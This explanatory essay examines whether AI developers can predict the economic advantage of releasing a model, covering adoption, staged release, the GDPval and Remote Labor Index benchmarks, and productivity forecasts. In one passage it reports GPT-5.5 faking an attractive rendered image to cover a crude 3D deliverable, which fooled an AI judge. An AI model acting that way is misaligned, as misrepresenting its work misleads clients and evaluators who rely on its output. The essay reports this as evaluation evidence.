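Suppose today's AI would earn a firm $10 million a year and installing it costs $12 million. Once installed, the system captures only a fifth of the value added by any later improvement in AI. If the firm expects next year's AI to be worth $15 million a year, deploying now yields $9 million over two years (10 − 12 + 11) and waiting a year yields $3 million (15 − 12), so the firm should deploy now. If it expects next year's AI to be worth $25 million a year, deploying now yields $11 million (10 − 12 + 13) and waiting yields $13 million (25 − 12), so it should wait, even though today's AI is the same in both cases.

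A pilot could be better still. Suppose the firm learns enough from a $2 million pilot to get 20% more out of next year's AI. It would then earn $16 million (30 − 12 − 2).

Tewari, who works for an investment firm, derives these results from theory and has not tested them on real firms. Tewari's model also leaves out competition, and a firm in the ten-firm market might not dare to wait while its rivals deployed. The theory does show how a release can affect adoption of AI models that don't exist yet, because a developer that releases a much better model this year may convince customers that next year's will be better still.

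David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily control a technology early on, but they don't yet know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

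Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, people could still easily change how they designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time everyone could see it, other technologies had come to depend on the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that control also becomes difficult for a political reason, because groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it. A company that has replaced its support staff with an AI model would belong to such a group, and would also be among the first to know how much it had gained.

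Croy objects that Collingridge treats prediction as all or nothing. People can foresee some of the effects of many technologies with some accuracy. The consequences of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to predict than those of a petrol car in 1908. The consequences of most new AI models are also easier to predict, because these models resemble earlier ones that millions of people have used.

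### Forecasting who will adopt

Croy's point suggests that developers could forecast adoption instead of treating it as unknown. Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, and that at least 700 million people use leading systems every week. In some countries, more than half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the rate is probably below 10%. A forecaster could reasonably extend these trends by a year or two.

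However, a forecast of total adoption leaves out which firms will adopt the model, and that matters most for advantage. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that five of the ten firms will have the model next year. A particular firm will then hold 13.6% of the market if it is one of the five and 6.4% if it is not, so the forecast is little help in predicting that firm's share.

Usage data suggests that even the overall pattern of adoption is hard to predict. MIT FutureTech describes research by Andrey Fradkin and coauthors on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch easily between models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 mostly took users from Anthropic's previous model, and other companies immediately lost few or no users to it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gained users quickly without displacing many models, so it may have increased total use. Older models often kept customers despite the ease of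 switching. Benchmark comparisons would not have shown which of these patterns to expect.

Longer forecasts are much less reliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. A year earlier, the second figure had been 2164. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but wording may account for some of the gap, because different phrasings can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

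Financial markets also provide forecasts, which investors back with money. According to MIT FutureTech, Maryam Farboodi and Isaiah Andrews found that long-term bond yields consistently fell after major model releases. Investors may have concluded that AI would raise growth less than they had thought or, on another theory presented at the same workshop, that an AI catastrophe was less likely. Either way, bond yields reflect expectations about the whole economy and do not indicate which company will lead it.

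The third premise is therefore too strong if it means that developers know nothing about adoption. They can forecast it roughly for a country or an industry over a short period. But advantage depends on the order in which competitors adopt a model and how well each uses it, which developers are much less able to forecast.

### Does the argument also defeat misuse testing?

An attacker also has to adopt a model and learn to use it, and defenders respond, so the harm from misuse depends on more than the model. Developers still test for misuse and act on the results, which suggests that these factors don't make advantage impossible to measure.

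Developers can assess the risk of misuse before release partly because they don't need to predict the outcome, only to find that a model might give a plausible attacker serious help. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Developers could not use the same rule for economic advantage. No test could rule out that some firm will gain an advantage from a useful model, so nearly every release would need additional safeguards.

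Interference also matters less in biology than in cybersecurity. One novice's success in biology doesn't undo another's, but defenders against cyberattacks can use the same model to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. The objection is therefore largely correct for cyberattacks, because forecasting the damage requires assumptions about defenders that are nearly as uncertain as assumptions about a firm's rivals.

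### Releasing a model in stages

The strongest practical objection is that a developer can release a model in stages, first giving a limited group access through its own servers and widening access later. The developer can accept all three premises and still use the first stage to learn about adoption, integration and rivals' responses before most people have the model.

This is close to Collingridge's advice that decision-makers who can't predict a technology should prefer choices whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Croy replies that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some prediction of how serious the mistakes will be. A developer that releases a model slowly gives up revenue and may lose customers to a faster competitor, so it needs at least a rough idea of what it is trying to avoid.

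A developer can learn things from a limited hosted release that it cannot learn by testing the model alone. The developer can see from its own records which customers use the model, how often, for what kinds of work and whether they keep paying. If customers agree to share their results, it can also find out whether they close cases faster or sell more.

A developer can learn more by choosing at random which firms get access first. It could give half the applicants the model now and the other half in six months, and compare the two groups in the meantime. To study interference, it would also need to vary how many competitors have the model. Suppose there were forty separate cities, each with its own ten-firm market. The developer could give the model to no firms in ten of the cities, one firm in each of another ten, five in each of a third ten, and every firm in the rest. The average results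 would match four rows of the table above, and the developer would know before a general release that the 19% would not last.

This would measure economic advantage, which would refute the claim that nobody can measure it before a general release. But this method requires separate markets. Restaurants mostly compete within their own city, while accounting software companies may all compete in one national market. Countries all compete for military power in the same world, so a developer has no second world to compare it with.

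The forty-city experiment could also be too short. It would detect a change in market share within six months only if firms could adopt the model and win customers that quickly. If they first need two years to reorganize, a six-month stage may show only the J-curve's initial dip. By the time the gains appear, the developer will probably have replaced the model.

Firms in the comparison group may also use a different model, since a firm without access to one developer's new model can often buy a similar one from a competitor. The trial then measures how much better the new model is than the alternative. That difference is useful for the developer to know, but it may be far smaller than the effect of having AI at all.

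### Why early users are unusual

Early users are rarely typical. Developers may choose customers they trust, as OpenAI did when it gave GPT-6 Cyber to a vetted group, or they may accept firms that are keen to try new technology. Both methods are likely to favor organizations with better data and more engineers.

Suppose that 10% of firms are well prepared and would gain 20% in output from a new model, while the other 90% would gain 2%. The average gain across all firms is 3.8%. If well-prepared firms make up 80% of the early users, the average gain in the first stage is 16.4%, more than four times as high. Selecting randomly among applicants wouldn't fix this overestimate, because firms that apply may differ from firms that don't.

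The developer could correct the estimate by giving each group its proper weight if it knew which firms were well prepared and the first stage included enough well-prepared and poorly prepared firms. That is possible for traits it can record, such as a firm's size and industry. It is much harder for traits such as a manager's willingness to reorganize a department, which may matter more.

Early access can itself give a firm a lead, so the developer may create the advantage it is trying to measure. The firms that gain the most have a good reason not to tell anyone, including a developer that also supplies their competitors.

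### When the weights are public

Staged release works only while the developer controls access. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of options, from a chat-only app, to access for other companies' software, to weights that anyone can download. A developer can widen access in stages, but it can't undo the release of downloadable weights. Websites that host the weights can remove their copies, which makes the model harder for casual users to find, but people who have already downloaded it can keep using and sharing it.

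After an open-weight release, the developer also loses most of its information about use. It may know the model's download count, but one download might serve a student for an afternoon and another might run a company's entire support department. Researchers are working on ways to trace copies by marking the weights, but Bengio and colleagues say that making these marks survive changes to the model remains an unsolved problem.

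A developer could run a hosted stage first and publish the weights afterward. The hosted stage would provide some data, but the later users may be quite different. A hospital that refused to send patient records to an outside server may be willing to run the model on its own computers. Other users will retrain the model for languages or tasks that the hosted version handled badly. The developer would have to predict what these users will do from the behavior of hosted users, who adopted the model for different reasons and used it in different ways.

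Public weights may still lead to a smaller advantage than a long period of selective access. When everyone can download a model, no firm can gain a lead just because the developer chose it as an early customer. In the ten-firm market, all ten could get the model on the same day. They would return to equal shares only if they also had similar computers, engineers and data, and the developer would have no usage records to check whether they did.

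## What occupational task evaluations measure

A developer can't observe which firms will adopt an unreleased model, but it can test the model on work that firms pay people to do. OpenAI built the GDPval test for this purpose. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) point out that usage rates and growth figures show a technology's economic effects only after it has spread. They argue that testing a model's abilities directly lets people judge its economic relevance before most firms have adopted it. But the score can't show whether one firm will gain an advantage over another, because it is the same for every firm that buys the model.

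### How OpenAI built GDPval

OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in 2024. Within each sector, it picked the occupations with the largest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. OpenAI took each occupation's tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and used its model GPT-4o to classify them as digital or non-digital. An occupation counted as mostly computer-based if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by measures such as importance and frequency, were digital. Workers in the 44 selected occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

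OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the full list of occupations in GDPval, which includes lawyers, accountants, software developers, registered nurses and concierges. GDPval tests only the computer work in these jobs. A model can write a nurse's care plan but can't change a dressing, so a high score on the nursing tasks leaves out much of what a hospital pays nurses to do.

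Professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. They needed at least four years' experience and averaged 14, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. At least three human reviewers checked each task. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

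For the published results, OpenAI used 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. A grader from the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabeled pieces of work, including the human expert's. One comparison takes more than an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model.

The graders were not supposed to know which work came from a model, but they could sometimes have guessed. Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Claude tended to write in the first person.

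### What a win-or-tie rate means

The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred the model's work to the expert's or judged the two equally good. In OpenAI's first results, from September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, at 47.6%. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

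A model as good as the experts would have a win-or-tie rate above 50%, because ties count as successes. If graders called 14% of the comparisons ties, the model would win half of the remaining 86%, for a win-or-tie rate of 57% (43 + 14). GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that, so graders preferred its work to the experts' more often than the reverse.

More recent scores are harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, runs its own version of the test, GDPval-AA, on the public tasks. An AI judge compares the models' work, and the company converts the results into Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. A third-party copy of Artificial Analysis's page from June 2026 lists Claude Opus 4.8 first, with 1,890 points. Because GDPval-AA compares models only with each other, this rating can't show whether Opus 4.8 does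 better work than an accountant.

Even human graders often disagree. OpenAI measured 71% agreement between experts, on a scale where 100% means two experts always give the same verdict and 50% is what they would get by tossing a coin to choose between win and loss.

The win-or-tie rate also counts all losses equally. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing work, the most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% were "catastrophic", which covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost at most about 61% of its comparisons, so at most about 2% of all its work was catastrophic. A clinic that used 1,000 such documents a month might have up to 20 dangerous ones, and the win-or-tie rate would not help the clinic find them.

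### A quote for medical equipment

In one published task, which Brand and Burnham summarize, the model plays an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer who must prepare a quote for a prospective client. The model receives the request and a price spreadsheet, and has to look up certain World Health Organization standards online and produce an Excel file.

A real account manager would probably have done a lot of work before reaching this point. She might have phoned the client and learned that it needs twelve monitors, not the ten in its email. She might also have noticed that the price list was last year's, or heard from a colleague that the client still owes money for its previous order. In GDPval, the task writer has already settled such questions and supplies only the files the model needs. The test also leaves out tasks that require a company's own software, personal data or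 conversations with other people.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this help matters by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter prompts omitted details such as where in the files to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse on them and struggled especially to work out the context. But the experiment used an earlier set of tasks, so its results can't be compared directly with the main ones.

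Graders rated 89% of the original prompts as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as instructions at work, and fewer than 3% as overspecified. The prompts may therefore be realistic for a junior employee whose manager has already decided what to ask for, but they are much less realistic for the manager, who has to make that decision.

APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, requires the model to find the relevant documents among irrelevant ones, including files about other clients. The top score in February 2026 was 30%, far below GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval. This gap is only weak evidence that irrelevant documents lower models' performance, because Mercor also deliberately made its tasks hard for models.

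Some GDPval tasks will become easier over time even if models do not improve. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as though that period were still to come, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

### From 100 times faster to 12% faster

OpenAI announced that models could do GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts. It acknowledged that these figures count only the model's running time and fees. Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out what happens if an expert checks the model's work and redoes the task whenever the work isn't good enough:

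expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task alone and 109 minutes to review the model's work. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%. If the expert reviews every output and redoes the task the other 61% of the time, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. An expert who uses the model therefore finishes only about 12% faster than one who works alone, even though the model works 90 times faster than the expert.

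The same method takes about 464 minutes with GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of the time, so an expert would finish sooner working alone. Review time also limits how much better models can speed up the work. Even if GPT-5 never lost, the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking its output, and the work would go about 3.6 times as fast as without the model.

The formula is probably too pessimistic in assuming that the expert starts again after every loss, since much of the losing work was acceptable. Reviewers may also get faster with practice. But the formula leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

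### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests models on entire projects that clients had already paid a freelancer to do. The research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI developed it. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, which represent more than 6,000 hours of labor and $140,000 in value. The projects come from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. One client wants a 3D model and pictures of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone, and another wants a 60-second cartoon advertising a tree-care company.

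Human evaluators compare the model's files with the freelancer's and judge them as a reasonable client would. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they find the model's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

The best rate was 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article, gives the newest results, from the November 10 leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%. The Center says the score doubles every three months. That pace has to slow soon, because it would take the leader past 100% in about four months.

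Part of the rise comes from giving models more time and better tools. In the first evaluations, a model had one hour and little useful software. By July 2026, it had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticize its drafts. Most of the rise probably comes from better models, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the researchers extended the time limit and added software.

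A model that can complete a project may still be an expensive way to do it. In July, the researchers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project, while the median project had sold for $200. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158). At a 41.3% automation rate, that cost would fall to about $360. Fable 5's actual cost was probably lower than $950, because most projects probably finished under the limit. However, a client would also have had to pay someone to identify the roughly one in six results that were acceptable.

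### Why one model can score 71% and 2.5%

As of early 2026, GPT-5.2 had won or tied 71% of its comparisons on GDPval but automated only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | 240 projects in 23 fields |
| Origin | Experts wrote the tasks for the test | Clients paid for the projects on Upwork |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
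| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| GPT-5.2's score | 71% | 2.5% |

Grading explains little of this gap, because both tests use human judges and count ties as successes. The RLI's longer projects may not explain much of it either. On GDPval, models do best on tasks that take people less than two hours, and worse as tasks get longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the RLI does not fall as human time rises. For that reason, the Center doesn't summarize the results with METR's time horizon, a measure based on task length.

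The kind of work is a better explanation. The RLI uses projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening, and Brand and Burnham note that models are generally weaker at such work than at text. Models also have more trouble when many files must be consistent with each other, such as the drawings and 3D model of a house.

Suppose a project has ten parts, the client rejects it if any part is bad, and a model gets each part right 90% of the time. If errors in different parts are independent, the whole project succeeds only 35% of the time (0.9^10). At 95% per part, it succeeds 60% of the time. A model that does most of each project competently could therefore have a low automation rate, and a small improvement in the model could raise that rate sharply. This is compatible with the Center's finding about length, because the number of parts need not depend on how many hours the project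 takes a person.

In February 2026, a law firm would have learned more about GPT-5.2 from GDPval, and an animation studio more from the RLI. Neither was a safe guide to how much of all office work the model could do. Freelance projects are easier to hand to an outsider than most office work, and even the RLI supplies complete instructions and leaves out conversations with the client.

### A test for every occupation

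GDPval covers fewer than 5% of American occupations. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, set out to cover all 1,016 in O*NET with a collection of tests called EconEvals. They began with 4.5 million public conversations between people and chatbots, but found enough suitable requests for only 143 of O*NET's 2,087 work activities. To fill the gaps, they had a language model play a worker in each occupation and write requests that worker might make. They estimate that their requests cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's.

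Wan and colleagues then scored ten models on 226 of these benchmarks. The models were cheap or already old, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none came from the generation that leads the RLI. Another language model graded each answer by comparing it with one from o3-mini, an older OpenAI model.

This judge strongly favored gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Of the 37 tests based on real requests that had a clear winner, gpt-oss-120b won 35, ahead of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It may be the best of the ten models at this work, but a judge biased toward its style would have produced the same ranking.

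The Center for AI Safety found that AI judges can be badly wrong. The center adjusted an AI judge until it agreed with human evaluators about older models, then tested it on two newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered was crude and untextured. A judge would miss this if it never opened the 3D file.

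The Center's judge still put the models in nearly the right order, and EconEvals asks for text, which is easier to check than a 3D file. EconEvals' rankings are therefore more trustworthy than any claim about how good the answers are in absolute terms.

EconEvals' rankings also partly resemble GDPval's. For the 43 occupations that Wan and colleagues could match, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.67, where 1 means that both tests rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. In most comparisons, EconEvals predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did. A developer could use EconEvals as a cheap early check, but it would miss much of what makes GDPval demanding, since GDPval's tasks often require tools, web searches and finished documents.

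### How exposure differs from use

Wan and colleagues also estimated exposure, which is how much of a task or occupation AI could speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Researchers usually estimate exposure by giving a person or a model a list of AI's abilities and asking how much time these would save on a task. Wan and colleagues instead had a language model play a worker who breaks the task into steps, then estimates how long each takes and how much a chatbot would help. They repeated the simulation three times for each task and took the median.

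The two methods can produce very different estimates. For a restaurant host taking reservations, the older method estimates that AI saves 80% to 100% of the time the task takes. The new estimate is 0% to 25%, because the simulated host objects that someone still has to phone customers when a table becomes free, which a chatbot can't do without a connection to the restaurant's systems.

The simulations suggest that AI could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half the tasks in 46.6% of 857 occupations. The older method gives 68.7% for the same occupations. Neither estimate accounts for whether workers will use AI.

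Even the lower figure can sound more dramatic than it is, because a job can count as exposed when AI saves only a modest amount of time. If a job's tasks all take equally long and AI saves exactly a quarter of the time on half of them, the job counts, and the worker saves 12.5%, or five hours in a 40-hour week. Many exposed jobs would save more. Wan and colleagues stress that exposure guarantees neither higher productivity nor job losses.

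Wan and colleagues then compared their estimates with Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude chatbot. Of the 7,159 tasks for which they predicted savings of at least a quarter, 79.4% had little or no recorded use. They favor the explanation that workers have not yet discovered what AI can do for them, and compare this with the slow spread of earlier technologies.

More ordinary explanations are possible. The data covers only Claude, and many workers use other chatbots. A task counted as little used if it made up less than 0.0025% of work-related conversations on Claude's website, so a task that only a few thousand people do could fall below that line even if all of them used Claude for it. The simulated workers' estimates of the savings may also be wrong. Wan and colleagues did not time any real workers, so a language model estimated both how long a task takes and how much a language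 model helps.

The usage data lends the estimates some support. Among the 2,017 tasks for which people noticeably used Claude, 73.3% had predicted savings of at least a quarter, compared with roughly 40% of O*NET's tasks overall. The simulations also help explain why AI doesn't help. Apart from physical work, the obstacles often include privacy rules and company software that a chatbot can't reach. A firm could remove some of these obstacles without waiting for a better model, and doing so before its competitors might give it an advantage that no benchmark would have predicted.

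### Do economic benchmarks measure anything distinct?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks, which found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity. Zhu asks whether economic benchmarks measure anything that general capability tests miss. If they don't, a rise in a model's GDPval score is mainly evidence that the model has become more capable in general.

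Zhu took scores from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in July 2026. The main analysis covers 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular setting. Four of the benchmarks are economic: GDPval, one test of command-line work and two tests of multi-step tool use.

Zhu first looked for factors, which are hidden traits that would explain why certain scores rise and fall together. If economic work required a separate ability, models that were unusually good at GDPval for their general ability would tend to be unusually good at the other economic tests too. Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, because newer models do better at nearly everything, and used a rule fixed in advance to decide how many factors were real. Only one general factor met the rule, so there was no separate factor for the economic benchmarks.

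The second analysis seems to contradict this. Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark at a time and tried to predict them from the other 11. A model's average score on those 11 explained about 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Three separate factors explained about 81%, and the improvement was too consistent to be luck. The benchmarks therefore contain some information that a single score leaves out.

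School grades show how both findings can be true. A student's overall average predicts her chemistry grade well, and her separate averages in mathematics and languages predict it slightly better, but this doesn't show that chemistry is a separate talent. Likewise, in Zhu's data the three factors also gave better predictions for the eight non-economic benchmarks, so the extra information isn't specific to economic work.

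Both findings have weaknesses. The first analysis used only 96 configurations, so it could easily miss a small economic factor. The second finding depends on the statistical method. The advantage of three factors disappeared when Zhu used decision trees, although these made worse predictions overall. Zhu also kept the other economic benchmarks in the data when predicting each hidden one. Removing all four at once would have better tested whether they add anything.

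Zhu's study makes EconEvals' correlation with GDPval look less impressive. The average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks on the leaderboard Zhu used was 0.79, higher than the 0.67 between EconEvals and GDPval. The two studies cover different models, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a decent correlation with GDPval is not enough to show that a test measures economic ability in particular.

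Even if GDPval had its own factor, that wouldn't make it a measure of economic value, because Zhu compared benchmarks only with other benchmarks. To find out whether a model with a higher score is worth more to an employer, researchers would have to compare scores with something other than benchmark results, such as how much work people complete with each model.

### What a high score supports

A high GDPval score is good evidence that a model is useful to someone who can describe a piece of office work fully, supply the right files and check the result. Brand and Burnham expect models with near-perfect scores to change jobs roughly as AI has already changed programming, with people spending less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it. They don't expect such scores to mean that a model could take over a whole profession. Similarly, the RLI's 41.3% automation rate applies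 to its 240 projects, not to all remote work.

A high score is much weaker evidence of reliability. Suppose two models each win or tie 90% of the time on accounting tasks. The first always succeeds at nine kinds of task and always fails at the tenth. The second fails one time in ten at every kind. An accounting firm could learn to keep the tenth kind of task for its staff and trust the first model with the rest, but it would have to check everything the second model did. GDPval's graders judge three attempts at each task, so OpenAI could use the results to tell such models apart, but the win-or-tie rate averages the attempts.

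A high score also doesn't show that a model can work unsupervised. In both GDPval and the RLI, a person decides which results are good enough by comparing them with a professional's finished version. At work, someone would have to decide without that version, and models are not yet good at judging their own results. The Center for AI Safety found that AI agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output, so it added a second agent to criticize the first one's work. Even with a critic, an agency that gave all 240 freelance projects to a model with a 41.3% automation rate would have to find the 141 or so results that were worse than a freelancer's.

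## From task scores to output and jobs

A model that completes 41.3% of freelance projects won't raise a company's output by 41.3%. Anyone forecasting output or employment from a task score has to assume how much of a job consists of such tasks, how much time the model saves on them after subtracting the time spent checking its results, and what the employer does with the time saved. GDPval and similar tests provide some evidence about the time saved, but very little about the other two assumptions.

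### When 60% of a job gets ten times faster

Suppose AI can do 60% of a job ten times as fast as a person can, while the other 40% takes as long as before. In a 40-hour week, the 24 hours of work that AI can do shrink to 2.4 hours. Adding the other 16 hours brings the total to 18.4, so the whole job goes 2.17 times as fast.

Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, made this argument in 1967 about computers with several processors, and engineers still call it Amdahl's law. With an extra term for checking, the formula is:

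speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s + c]

Here p is the share of the job that AI can do, s is how many times faster AI does it, and c is the time spent checking, as a share of the job's original time. If checking takes 20% of the original time, or eight hours a week, the work takes 26.4 hours including checking, and the speedup falls to 1.52.

Making the model faster hardly helps. If the model worked 100 times faster than a person instead of ten, the speedup would rise only from 1.52 to 1.65. Halving the checking time instead would raise it to 1.79. A developer can measure a model's speed before release, but the amount of checking depends on how much a mistake would cost the customer, and p depends on how the customer divides up its jobs.

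### A rule for the whole economy

Economists use a very similar calculation for entire countries. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates how much AI will add to productivity over ten years with a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how improvements in parts of an economy add up:

productivity gain ≈ affected tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving on those tasks

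For the job above, before any checking, the rule gives 60% × 90%, or 54%, the share of the week that AI freed.

Acemoglu starts from research suggesting that AI could affect tasks worth about 20% of the economy. He assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate only 23% of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6%. He then averages two early studies, of professional writing and customer support, to estimate savings of 27% of labor costs. Labor makes up a little more than half the cost of the tasks, so the total saving is about 15%. The productivity gain is therefore about 0.7% (4.6% × 15%) over the decade. GDP rises somewhat more because firms also invest in new equipment, and Wan and colleagues give his range for GDP growth over the decade as roughly 0.9% to 1.6%.

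The 23% is the input most open to doubt. It comes from a computer vision study summarized in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*. The researchers compared the wages firms pay for visual tasks with the cost of building a system to do them. In their example, a bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time inspecting ingredients. Automating the inspections would save about $14,000 a year, much less than a custom vision system would cost.

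The same research estimates that if suppliers sold vision systems to whole industries at competitive prices, automation would be worthwhile for tasks that account for up to 88% of the wages paid for such work. Developers already sell language models this way, with millions of customers renting the same model. Replacing 23% with 88% in Acemoglu's rule gives a productivity gain of about 2.6% over a decade, which is nearly four times his estimate but still small.

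### The same theorem with Anthropic's data

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic's economists, used the same theorem and got a much larger estimate. It sampled one million conversations on Claude's website and one million records from companies that connect Claude to their own software, all from one week in November 2025. Claude then estimated how long each task would take a person working alone and how long it took with Claude's help. The average estimated speedup was nine times for website requests that take a high school education to understand and twelve times for college-level requests.

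Appel and colleagues calculated from these speedups that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth for a decade, which would leave productivity about 20% higher than without AI. Much of the difference from Acemoglu's result comes from the assumed savings. A ninefold speedup saves 89% of a worker's time on a task, while Acemoglu assumes a saving of 27%.

They then reduced the savings on each kind of task in proportion to how often Claude failed at it. They also allowed for bottlenecks within jobs. For instance, a teacher may prepare lessons faster with AI but still spend as many hours in the classroom.

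| Calculation | Added growth a year, website data | Added growth a year, company data |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Corrected for failed tasks | 1.2 points | 1.0 points |
| Corrected for failed tasks and bottlenecks | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |

The bottleneck correction depends on how easily a worker can do more of the tasks that AI speeds up and fewer of the others. Appel and colleagues' uncorrected method assumes that this is fairly easy. For the job in the first example, leaving out time spent checking the AI's work, it would give a speedup of about 4 (10^0.6). Their corrected formula, which is Amdahl's law, would give 2.17. Nobody has measured which is more accurate for most jobs. If switching between tasks is easier than the uncorrected method assumes, the added growth could be 2.2 to 2.6 percentage points a year, before allowing for failed tasks.

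The estimate depends more on how often a task must appear to be counted than on either correction. Appel and colleagues counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. If they had lowered the cutoff to 15, the uncorrected estimate would have been about 5 points a year. They chose 200 because it reproduced their earlier estimate from a smaller sample, so the 1.8 points don't independently confirm that estimate.

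Claude also judged whether it had succeeded at each task, and the failure correction relies on those judgments. Anthropic's economists checked such ratings against a human researcher's on a small set of conversations and call them "directionally accurate". Ratings with that level of accuracy may be good enough for comparing kinds of work, but they're a weak basis for a growth forecast, particularly one from a company that sells the model.

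### What separates 1.6% a decade from 10% a year

Wan and colleagues contrast Acemoglu's estimate with the suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could enable GDP to grow by 10–20% a year. An economy growing that fast would be 2.6 to 6.2 times as large after ten years. Acemoglu estimates that AI would add a total of 0.9–1.6% to GDP over the whole decade, on top of ordinary growth.

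No plausible inputs to Acemoglu's rule would produce Amodei's numbers. Even if AI affected every task in the economy and saved 15% on each, the gain would be 15%, which an economy growing at 10% a year achieves in about 18 months. The rule adds up savings on work that people already do, and each saving happens once. To sustain growth of 10% a year, AI would have to keep producing new technologies that bring further savings or new products.

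Amodei does assume this. According to saanyaojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, he considers such growth plausible once AI "meaningfully accelerates science". Acemoglu's estimate leaves that effect out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this omission the paper's biggest problem and argues that even a mild change in how research is done could double productivity growth. The objection is a good one because doubling productivity growth would add far more than 0.7% over a decade. But productivity in rich countries grows by only 1% or 2% a year, so doubling that rate would still leave growth well below 10%.

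The two forecasts also differ on whether people remain a bottleneck. If AI can do only 60% of a job, the rest limits the speedup to 2.5 times, however fast the model becomes. If it can do all of the job, that limit disappears, and a country can add workers by building more computers. RAND, a research organization, simulated growth with AI that only assists people and with AI that can replace them completely. Annual growth was 3.8 percentage points higher on average in the second case, and the median difference was 2.6 points. RAND calls its results an upper bound because they assume that developers can make such systems safe and deploy them successfully. Even so, 3.8 points is less than half the gap between ordinary growth of about 2% and Amodei's lower figure.

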